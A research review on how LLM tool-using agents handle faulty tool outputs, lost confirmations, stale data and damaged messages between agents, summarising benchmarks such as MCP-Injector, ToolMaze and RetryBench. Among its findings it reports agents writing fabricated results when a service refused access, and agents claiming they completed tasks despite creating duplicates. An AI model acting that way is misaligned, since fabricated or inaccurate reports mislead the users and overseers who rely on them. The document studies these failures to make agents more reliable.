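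A request in ToolUniverse passes through several layers. The agent calls a wrapper, a small program that translates the request for a particular database. The wrapper calls the database's programming interface (API), which fetches the data. Each layer can lose information. For example, the AMPSphere database shows on its website how likely a peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells, but its API omits both figures.

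To find such gaps, the researchers gave a language-model agent the documentation, release notes and known bugs of each database and had it look for inconsistencies between the layers. They turned each suspected gap into concrete questions for a second agent. The questions did not mention the gap, so the agent had no special reason to look for it. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 databases and confirmed 91 silent failures.

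Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Comparatively few arose because the agent misread information that had reached it intact. Missing data was the most common problem, followed by trouble with searching, filtering or ranking. The list by Iannillo and colleagues has no separate category for incomplete data, so a test based on it could easily leave out the most common fault in this audit.

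The 91 failures are 46% of the test cases, but Singh and colleagues aimed the cases at suspected gaps, so 46% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests fail. This kind of audit also works best for permanent gaps that someone can find by comparing documents. It would probably miss a database that returned outdated records only when it was busy.

In tests with a single tool, the agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login or an unavailable database. It often gave no warning when a result might be incomplete.

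## Experiments with faulty tool outputs

The audit of ToolUniverse examined gaps that already existed. To test an agent against other faults, researchers create the faults themselves, usually with a proxy between the agent and its tools. MCP-Injector, the proxy that Iannillo and colleagues built, looks like a tool server to the agent and like an agent to the real server, so neither needs any changes. It handles each tool call in four steps:

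1. Observe. It reads which tool the agent is calling and with what arguments, such as a request for the number of units in stock.
2. Decide. It checks whether a fault is already active and, if not, draws one at random from a weighted list.
3. Act. For a wrong value, it forwards the request and alters the server's reply. For a delay, it waits before replying, and for an explicit error it can answer without contacting the server at all.
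4. Record. It logs every fault that it injects.

The software provides six kinds of fault, called operators, and a null injector. The table shows what each might do to the reply "40 units left at 09:00".

| Operator | What the proxy does | What the agent might get |
|---|---|---|
| Null injector | Passes the reply through | "40 units left at 09:00" |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | "41 units left at 09:00" |
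| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values | "733 units left at 02:15" |
| Invalid output | Changes the type of the data | A bare number where the agent expects text |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | "Access denied" |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | The correct reply, late |
| Silent drop | Never replies | Nothing |

Each fault also follows a permanent, transient or intermittent schedule. Intermittent faults were very rare because the settings gave them a probability of at most 10% per call, and half of the runs with faults contained no more than two calls.

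### An experiment with 1,350 runs

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Each model ran in three frameworks, which pass messages between a model and its tools: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark. The 25 tasks included converting units, searching a map and looking up national parks. The researchers ran every combination of model, framework and task three times without the proxy, three times with the null injector and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs.

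A language model scored the results from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs counted as zero. The average score for completing the task was 8.08 with the null injector and 3.23 with faults, a drop of 60%. Most runs still finished, and among those that finished under both conditions, the score fell almost as much, from 8.26 to 3.53. The null injector itself made no statistically significant difference.

In 55 of the 450 fault-injection runs, no fault reached the agent, either because the agent never called a tool or because the fault was intermittent and never occurred. Excluding these runs, the drop was 67%.

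Much of this loss was probably unavoidable. Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the weighted list, which follows the mix in public bug reports, and 99.5% of the faults that occurred. Once the proxy drew a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent chose. If the fault was an explicit error, neither retrying nor switching tools could produce the missing data, so the agent could only answer from memory or say that it had no answer.

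The scores rewarded completing the task more than reporting a failure. In one run, an agent computed unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. In another, an agent explained that it could not search the map, offered to try a different approach, and scored 0. Under faults, scores fell by only 19% on the unit conversion task, compared with 97% on a task that needed live data about video games. The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore reflects both poor fault handling and missing information, and the experiment can't separate the two.

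### Does a larger model tolerate faults better?

The paper's title claims that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". Under faults, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.2 to 9.3, so it could be due to chance. About half of this gap also appeared with the null injector, when the larger model completed 96.9% of its runs and the smaller one 99.1%.

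Of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs, 18 hit the 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on the same desktop computer, where a larger model usually takes longer per step, so slowness may explain part of the gap. When the larger model finished under faults, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26).

Iannillo and colleagues also compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but the confidence interval ran from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. Agents kept only about 40% of their score overall, so even a large benefit from scale could have gone undetected.

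Two models from one family can't establish a general rule about scale. This mix of faults also gave the larger model few chances to do better, because better reasoning can't recover the data when, for example, every tool returns "access denied".

The paper suggests that the choice of framework matters more than model size. Faults lowered agents' scores by 0.93 points more in the MCP-Bench loop than in LangChain (p = 0.048), and by 0.84 points more in OpenAI's framework than in LangChain (p = 0.074). The first result only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05, without correction for the number of comparisons. The MCP-Bench loop also makes many more calls, so it had 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's framework. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

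The frameworks led to clearly different behavior after a fault. Agents in the MCP-Bench loop called a different tool 68% of the time, while the most common reaction in the other two frameworks was to stop calling tools and write an answer. The larger model's written reasoning, which only the MCP-Bench loop recorded, often included a guess that a parameter was wrong. None of the reasoning that the researchers examined correctly established whether a fault was permanent or temporary. One agent repeated the same failing call 12 times in a row.

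### Announced errors and wrong values

MCP-Injector's results mix faults that come with an error message and faults that don't. *ChaosLLM*, a small 2025 pilot by Iannillo, separated them. It gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) five simple tasks, such as converting 150 euros to dollars at a rate of 1.1. Each model did every task three times with each of five faults, which lasted for the whole run. Each row of the table covers 45 runs.

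| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer without a warning | Timeout or error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| No reply | 15 | 2 | 28 |

(The text of the paper gives 26 wrong answers for slightly wrong replies, but the counts in its own table add up to 24.)

Slightly wrong replies caused more than half of all the wrong answers. The models could have noticed many of these replies by doing the arithmetic themselves, as they roughly did when the calculator returned nonsense. The 15 correct answers in the last row are little evidence of fault tolerance, because the agent never called the tool that would have hung in those runs. On tasks this easy, an agent can look robust only because it doesn't need its tools.

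In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the same contrast on harder tasks. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks that take 5 to 15 calls each. Every task comes in five versions, one without a fault and four with different faults. Each fault is either an announced error or a well-formed reply with wrong content, and it either clears after one call or lasts for the whole run.

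In 300 of the tasks, the agent can reach the goal with more than one tool. The fault affects whichever tool the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so the agent can usually work around a permanent fault, unlike in MCP-Injector's experiment. The other 100 tasks have no alternative, so the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and report the problem.

The main measure is the recovery rate, the share of runs in which the agent handled the fault correctly, counting only runs in which it met the fault. The table gives averages for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

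| | Fault clears after one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Announced error | 81% | 38% |
| Well-formed wrong reply | 28% | 18% |

A retry would fix both faults in the left column, so the fall from 81% to 28% mostly measures how often agents fail to notice a wrong reply. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, but only because agents handled even the announced ones badly. Agents also made unnecessary calls while recovering. Zhu and colleagues calculate this inefficiency as 1 − c*/c, where c is the number of calls the agent made after the fault and c* is the fewest it needed. An agent that needed four calls and made eight scores 0.5, and a failed run scores 1. The average score was above 0.7 for wrong replies that persisted.

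The prompt in these runs warned the agent that tools might fail, asked it to consider whether each result made sense, and told it to stop and report any step that no tool could complete. Without the warning, the agents did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when there was no fault. When one reply was wrong, it completed 7% without the warning and 43% with it. On announced temporary errors, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 49% to 76%, almost its fault-free rate of 77%. Adding a few sentences to the prompt made a large difference for some models, although, as Zhu and colleagues emphasize, a warning solves only part of the problem.

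ToolMaze probably underestimates how hard it is to catch wrong values. Its false replies contain errors such as physical impossibilities, internal contradictions, missing fields or irrelevant content, and a careful reader could spot most of these from the reply alone. The same reader couldn't tell from the reply that a count of 400 units should have been 40.

The benchmark also provides a second test of the claim about scale. Across the six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.85 percentage points in fault-free success and 4.88 points in recovery. On these figures, larger models recover more often, though the improvement is slow. The six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size, so the exact slopes deserve little confidence. The ranking of the leading models is also open to doubt, because Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5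 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the tasks, and these two models then took the top two places.

### Repeated runs and reworded tasks

An agent that recovers from a fault once may not do so the next time. If it succeeds in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and ten times in a row only 35% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) therefore measures how often an agent succeeds in all of k runs. It also varies how much the task is reworded (ε) and how intense the faults are (λ). A reworded task might use synonyms, present its conditions in a different order or include irrelevant details.

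Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in a ReAct design, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and a Reflexion design, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. The tests used three levels of rewording and two levels of fault intensity, zero and a medium level at which 15% to 20% of tool calls went wrong. Each configuration ran twice, and a separate set of 320 runs compared types of fault, for a total of 1,280 runs. The oracle was ordinary code that checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking.

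Rewording reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, a difference of 14 runs in 160. Faults reduced success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. A test that injects faults only into neatly worded tasks will therefore overestimate how well an agent performs when it has to handle both faults and rewording.

Gupta's more specific conclusions rest on very few runs. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be chance. Gupta also reports that limits on the number of requests did the most damage. When these were the only faults, 75 of 80 runs succeeded, compared with 77 of 80 for a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs. Incomplete replies, which come without an error message, seemed almost harmless, with 78 successes in 80. This doesn't fit well with ToolMaze's results, perhaps because Gupta's tasks were easier and most calls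 had no fault. Gupta's two models are also much older than the best ones in ToolMaze.

### The same error in a different place

An agent's reaction to a tool error can depend on how the error message reaches it, even when the message is clear. A language model reads its conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and errors normally arrive in tool messages. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) moved the same error to other places and recorded what the model did next. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

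The researchers distinguish three kinds of error, each with a clear right response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the argument if the error names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. In the first study, with 60 invented scenarios, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly, even without advice about what to do.

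Removing the failed call, however, had a serious side effect in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permission error in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool message. It stopped in only 2% of cases when the researchers removed the failed call and added a note to the user's message that described the error and advised the model to stop. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped in 100% of cases. For most other models, the note worked about equally well whether the failed call was removed or kept.

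Woo and colleagues then built the last form into the software that runs the models. The software had to recognize each error and choose the advice automatically. On ToolMaze's announced errors, success rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Giving the agent advice based on the exact kind of error raised success by another 17 to 19 points. On Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of 24 longer tasks, the automatic advice had no measurable effect.

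In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write the results to a file, but the service refused access. Without the added note, the agent wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs. With the note, it wrote no such file and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test covered only six tasks, each run with two models, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere. All the experiments used settings under which a model always gives the same output for the same input, and most agents don't run that way.

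### Choosing a response

A reported error shows that something is wrong and often what kind of problem it is. The agent then has to choose the right response, and the experiments by Woo and colleagues suggest that clear advice in the right place helps. When a wrong value arrives in the correct format, the agent first has to find a reason to doubt it, which may come from a rule about possible values, the model's own knowledge or a second source.

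Software can learn some of the rules for tool replies from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a monitor that uses rules learned this way. When a reply breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the reply unchanged but adds a notice that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with wrong replies, these notices raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, a notice without the list of tools brought no improvement, so the agents seem to have needed the alternatives more than the warning.

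The monitor caught 79.6% of the wrong replies and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of correct ones. If false alarms are independent, a task with 11 calls has about a 14% chance of at least one. Detection fell to 46% for faults unlike those the monitor's rules covered. In AppWorld, another test environment, the notices had no measurable net effect.

Taken together, the experiments support different responses to different replies:

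| What comes back | What to try first | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary error, such as "service unavailable" | Retry after a pause, a limited number of times | Use an alternative tool |
| An error that names a wrong argument | Correct the argument and call again | Ask the user for the right value |
| "Tool permanently removed" | Use an alternative tool | Stop and tell the user |
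| "Access denied" | Stop and tell the user | |
| Nothing | Stop waiting after a set time, then retry | Use an alternative tool |
| An impossible value, such as -40 units | Retry once, in case the fault has cleared | Use an alternative tool |
| A plausible value that may be wrong, such as 400 units | Cross-check it with an independent source | Ask the user before acting on it |

"Access denied" has its own row because the refusal may be deliberate, and an agent that looks for another way in could be evading a restriction. The advice to retry applies to calls that only read data. If a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, retrying may send the payment twice.

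A cross-check fails if both sources are wrong in the same way, as can happen with a car's wheel-speed sensors or with two stock tools that read from the same database. Cross-checking every value would also roughly double the number of calls, so cross-checks make most sense before an action that is expensive or hard to reverse. The purchasing agent could accept the count for a routine report but ask someone to check the shelf before cancelling a large order.

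## Experiments with lost confirmations and stale state

Retrying is risky when a call changes something, because the change may already have happened. Suppose an agent sends a request to add the comment "refund approved" to a customer's support ticket and never gets a reply. The request may have been lost, the reply may have been lost, or the request may still be in a queue. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

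| What the agent does next | The request disappeared | The reply disappeared | The request is still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again | One comment | Two comments | Two comments |
| Assumes success | No comment, though the agent reports one | One comment | One comment, later |
| Stops and reports that it doesn't know | No comment until someone checks | One comment, but someone has to check | One comment, later, but someone who checks too early finds none |

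*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores an agent's decision against every case that fits what the agent saw. An oracle that only counted comments at the end would pass an agent that retried blindly and got lucky.

The case in the last column can occur even on a single computer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a command that the agent's software reported as timed out after 3 seconds, although it kept running and finished its work.

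### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not. The sender can make the comment safe to repeat by attaching an idempotency key, an identifier it reuses whenever it repeats the request. The ticket system stores the key with its reply. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored reply without adding another comment.

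This works only if the first request included the key and the ticket system still stores it. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keep keys for 24 hours by default.

A key prevents a second comment, but after a crash the agent's software still has to find out whether there is a first one. It can do this with a ledger, a lasting record of the actions it has started and finished, and with reconciliation, which means asking the ticket system what happened. An interrupted comment would go through these steps:

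1. The agent proposes the comment. Its software gives the action an identity and marks it "in flight" in the ledger.
2. The software sends the request with a key based on that identity.
3. The ticket system adds the comment and stores the key.
4. The agent's software crashes before it can record the reply.
5. After restarting, the software finds the unfinished action in the ledger and asks the ticket system about it.
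6. The ticket system finds the comment, so the software marks the action as complete.

If the ticket system found no comment in step 6, the software could safely send the request again with the same key, even if the first request were still waiting. If that check were inconclusive, a person would have to look into it.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these safeguards in a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions. The experiment injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action took effect, and ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. A separate database recorded what happened at the target and served as the oracle. The counts in the table are the same for both platforms.

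| What the runtime lacked | Result without it | Result with the full runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, keys and reconciliation | Repeated effects in 117 of 200 crash and replay trials | 0 of 200 |
| Ledger and related functions | Successful recovery in 200 of 300 trials | 300 of 300 |
| Reconciliation only | Outcome unknown in 100 of 100 crashes after the action took effect | 0 of 100 |

The paper's title refers to the result in the last row. Without reconciliation, the runtime still did not repeat any actions, but after a crash it could never determine whether the action had happened.

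The first row is less surprising, because the simpler versions had no protection against repetition. Some repeated effects were also harmless. For example, repeating a ticket update could write the same values again.

The original trials with lost or delayed replies lacked proof that the fault had occurred, so Xu left them out of these counts and ran a separate test that recorded each fault. The simpler versions repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime never did. The simpler versions never moved a case to its next stage twice, because the target checked the current stage before each move.

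Because of its safeguards, the full runtime handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record of it, so when Xu made saving that record fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It covers one runtime, and Xu built the runtime, the target and the oracle. The 7,513 trials reuse 24 cases, so they are not independent of one another. The Linux trials repeat the same cases and are not an independent replication.

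Xu recorded 96 responses from two language models before the trials and replayed them in every version of the runtime. All versions therefore had to carry out the same actions, so differences between them can't come from a model choosing differently. But because the responses were fixed, the trials don't show how an agent would react to a timeout. It might check the ticket, retry with a new key, or tell the user that everything worked.

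### How live agents react

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested these reactions in 25,930 runs with nine models. The agents used six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and most runs included an instruction to do everything exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate.

| Fault | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
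|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply disappeared | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. This works if only the reply is missing. If the request is still on its way, the agent sees no effect and repeats the request, and both take effect. In the double-delivery case, nothing prompts the agent to check.

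Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, also found that checking before retrying helps. In a simulation with one model and 300 runs, checking reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task at the highest fault rate. However, the comparison group's prompt included an instruction to retry without checking, so the benefit would probably be smaller for an agent that already checks.

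Li proves that checking can't solve the problem completely. Suppose an agent repeats its request if it finds no comment after ten minutes. If the original request takes twenty minutes, the agent can't tell at the ten-minute check whether it is slow or lost, so it sends a second one. Without keys, any agent that always completes the task after a lost request will create a duplicate if the delay is long enough.

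Waiting is safe only if the longest possible delay is known. In tests with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, agents performed every action exactly once in 34% of runs. Waiting up to an hour before checking raised this to 84%, but the average run then took 50 simulated minutes. With keys, the rate was 92% and runs took about one minute.

When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent had left the key out of its first request or changed it for the retry. Liu and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt can cause a similar mistake. In a test with only four tasks, they showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in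 only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two larger models always chose the valid key.

Agents in Li's experiment caused duplicates less often when they had no way to check, because they usually asked a simulated human operator instead. Duplicates occurred in 13% of these runs, compared with about 30% of the runs in which agents could check but had no key. Agents also rarely noticed their duplicates, and in 90% of the runs that contained one, they reported that they had completed the task.

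### Eight anomalies in a workflow

A workflow can also go wrong when every call succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveler has paid €900 for a trip that won't take place.

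Trofimov and Novikov call this "uncompensated residue", one of eight anomalies in their catalog. The other seven can be illustrated with the same trip.

| Anomaly | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The flight booking times out, and the agent buys a second ticket | An idempotency key |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that the flight booking worked and confirms a trip without a seat | A way to look up the outcome |
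| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it bought a ticket | Looking up the outcome before the refund |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent cancels the trip but can't return the ticket | Price quotes before booking, or a provisional reservation |
| Premature externalization | The agent buys the ticket before a manager approves the trip, and the manager refuses | A provisional reservation |
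| Contaminated speculation | The agent sends out the address of a hotel that it has only reserved provisionally, then cancels the reservation | Waiting until the reservation is final |
| Conflicting externalization | Two agents edit the same booking at once, and the result depends on whose edit arrives last | A coordinator that puts the edits in order |
| Phantom compensation | The agent cancels the hotel, but a colleague who saw the booking has already taken a room there | Keeping the booking private until it is final |

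The catalog rests on reasoning about possible sequences of events, so it doesn't show how common each anomaly is. But Trofimov and Novikov also examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. The protocol's standard labels let a tool declare that it is idempotent, but they have no place for a key, an outcome lookup or a way to undo an action. About 26% of the tools had no labels, or 47% excluding one publisher that supplied almost half of the tools.

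In the budget example, the agent could have avoided the loss by comparing both prices before booking anything. But a price can change between the quote and the booking, and the agent would then be acting on stale information.

### When one agent changes what another has read

The same can happen when agents share data. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which one agent had to repair every service running a faulty software version, and another had to create a trial copy of one of these services with the same version as the original.

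1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the faulty version.
2. The copying agent reads the version of the original, which is still faulty.
3. The copying agent creates the trial copy with that version.
4. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the correct version.

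Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of tasks to conflict and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly, though the rate should be higher in ordinary use, where conflicts are less common. Locks, which stop other agents from changing data that one agent is using, gave much better results, but the agents finished barely faster than if they had taken turns. Restarting an agent whenever its data had changed was slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens.

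The paper's own method notifies an agent of a change and lets it decide whether its plan is affected. With this method, the agents worked 1.4 times as fast as when they took turns but produced about 5% fewer correct results. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered.

Agents can also overwrite each other's work even when none of them has read stale data. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same shared record, and the last write replaced the others. Work was lost without a warning in all 20 trials.

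An agent's own memory can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether models recognize that a stored memory is no longer valid, and the best model scored 55.2%. Models could often retrieve the newer information but failed to act on it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measured how often agents keep using commands that have stopped working during a task. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Adding a stored memory reduced these figures to 2.05 and 0.44 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because its notes preserved the old commands.

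### When old data does harm

Old data is harmful only if the fact has changed and the decision depends on the change. Suppose the warehouse's purchasing agent places an order when stock is below 50 units, and at 16:00 it reads a count of 40 from 09:00. If the stock hasn't changed, the count is still correct. If there are now 45 units, the count is wrong, but the agent should still place the order. If a delivery has raised the stock to 340, the agent orders goods it doesn't need.

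A tester who only delays the message may see no failures and conclude that the agent handles stale data well. To test this properly, the tester also has to change the stock enough that the right decision changes.

There are three common ways to guard against stale data:

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The agent discards a count after, say, one hour | The stock changes within the hour |
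| Re-reading | The agent asks for the count again just before it orders | The stock changes after the second reading, or the reading comes from an outdated copy |
| Version number | The agent sends the version it read, and the target rejects the order if the version has changed | The agent relied on another record whose version the target doesn't check |

An expiry time takes the least work, since the agent doesn't contact the source until the time runs out. The right length depends on how quickly the fact changes. If stock changes at random, once every eight hours on average, a count that is one hour old will be out of date about 12% of the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) gives the example of an agent that looks up exam grades. Checking again after a few seconds is pointless, but after a week the professor has probably finished grading.

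Re-reading shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed, but some time always passes between the reading and the action. *Position* (2026) points out that this gap is especially long for language models because they take time to generate their next step. The AWS outage of October 2025 arose in a gap between reading and acting. The second reading may also be stale. When agents in Li's experiment checked before repeating a request whose reply was lost, they caused duplicates in 13.4% of runs if the check used a lagging copy, and in 0.8% if it used up-to-date data.

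A version check closes the gap if the target compares the version and makes the change in a single step. It can also reject an order over a change that doesn't matter, such as a corrected spelling in the product's name. It protects only the records that the target checks. The copying agent read one service and created another, so a version check on the new service alone would have found nothing wrong. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent read a ticket and passed its decision on while another agent rewrote the ticket. The system checked versions only on writes, so it failed to stop a decision based on the old ticket in 3% of such sessions.

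A tester can tell these defenses apart by choosing when to change the stock count. Re-reading should catch a change made before the second reading, but only the version check can catch one made between the second reading and the order.

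## Experiments with faulty messages between agents

Agents working together can pass faults on to one another. If a message from the stock agent loses its second half on the way, the purchasing agent may act on the rest and pass the result to a third agent, with nothing to show that it is faulty. Several research teams have injected faults into groups of language-model agents. Their results seem to conflict on which arrangement of agents copes best, but the teams used the same names for different arrangements and tested different faults.

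### Three places to intercept a message

Zhou and colleagues used 100 tasks, which included shopping on a test website, answering questions about a discussion forum, repairing software and doing office work in a simulated company. Their injector can alter a message at three points. In the warehouse, these might be:

| Point | What the message contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An instruction or a request to a tool | "Find out how many units are left" |
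| Observation | What the tool or website returned | "40" |
| Evidence handoff | The finished result and the evidence for it | "40 units left at 09:00, according to the stock database" |

The main experiment had six faults. One was a lost request. The other five all affected the evidence handoff:

- The evidence never arrives.
- It misses its deadline.
- An old message arrives in its place.
- Part of the evidence is missing, although the format is still valid.
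- The message is complete, but its meaning has changed.

The researchers ran every task three times with each fault, on each of three models and in each of three topologies (which agents send messages to which others). The faults reached their targets in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these failed.

| Topology | How the evidence travels | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From a worker to a verifier, then to a decision agent | 3.3% |
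| Hierarchical | From a worker back to the supervisor that assigned the task | 3.2% |
| Flat | As in Sequential, but the worker also sends the evidence directly to the decision agent | 53.0% |

The overall failure rate of 80.2% combines two topologies that almost always failed with one that succeeded about half the time. It would have been different if the experiment had included more or fewer flat systems.

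### Why the flat topology did so much better

In the flat topology, the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision agent, so the decision agent still gets the original when a fault damages the message to the verifier. Five of the six faults affected that message, which is where the direct branch helps most.

A second set of runs spread the faults more evenly. The table compares the flat topology with the sequential one on the same tasks.

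| Fault | Advantage of Flat over Sequential |
|---|---|
| Lost request | 0.5 percentage points or less |
| Lost observation | 0.7 points or less |
| Altered observation | 0.3 points or less |
| Lost evidence | 66.5 points |
| Altered evidence | 42.3 points |

The average gap over these five faults is about 22 points, less than half the 50-point gap in the main experiment. If most faults in a deployed system occurred before the worker had finished, the advantage would almost disappear. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the result to a second path that the fault doesn't affect. This explanation supports sending important evidence by two routes, which a hierarchical system could also do.

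The success criterion also affects the figures. Some tasks required complete evidence as well as a correct answer. In one forum task, the injector removed three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted the message anyway. The run counted as a failure even though the final answer matched the expected one. In the shopping tasks, a fault may spoil the evidence after the agents have already done what the user wanted on the website.

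A strict criterion makes sense if someone must rely on the evidence, for example to approve a refund. But it means that 80.2% is not necessarily the share of runs in which agents gave a wrong answer. The criterion may also explain an odd result in the flat topology. When part of the evidence was missing, every software-repair and office-work run failed, although the decision agent had a complete copy from the worker. When the meaning of the evidence had changed, only 3.1% of the software-repair runs and 33.3% of the office-work runs failed.

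### Whether the agents can get the information again

The same fault can be harmless at one point and fatal at another. The table shows how often agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at website administration tasks after losing one kind of message. It includes only tasks that the agents completed when there were no faults.

| Topology | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
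| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker repeatedly reads a page and decides what to do next, so it may read the missing data on a later turn. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. The worker had finished reading by the time of the evidence handoff, and no agent called a tool again in any of the 110 matching runs.

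Agents never recovered from a lost request or observation in the forum, software and office tasks, because their workflow had no later step for fetching the data. A tester who injected faults only into the administration tasks would therefore greatly overestimate the agents' robustness.

Changing the model helped little. To separate the effect of a fault from tasks that were too hard anyway, Zhou and colleagues calculate

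loss = (faulted runs that failed although the same run without the fault succeeded) / (all faulted runs whose fault-free counterpart succeeded).

In the sequential and hierarchical topologies, the loss was between 96.5% and 97.2% for all three models. In the flat topology, it ranged from 36.8% to 61.6%. Changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat topology fixed 19.3% to 27.0%.

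As with the permanent tool faults in MCP-Injector's experiment, better reasoning can't restore data that never arrives. The three models tested here were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, so this experiment doesn't show how the strongest models would have used the information that did arrive.

### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues had complete enough records to classify 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total. Of these, 20.7% were silent, meaning the agents carried on after the fault as if nothing were wrong.

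| Fault | Share of classified failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Partial evidence | 76.2% |
| Evidence with a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| Old message | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence | 0% |
| Missed deadline | 0% |

A complete loss of evidence stops the workflow, so somebody notices, but the next agent can process partial evidence as usual if its format is valid. The overall figure of 20.7% depends on how often the researchers injected each fault. A system that mostly suffers from partial messages would have a far higher share of silent failures.

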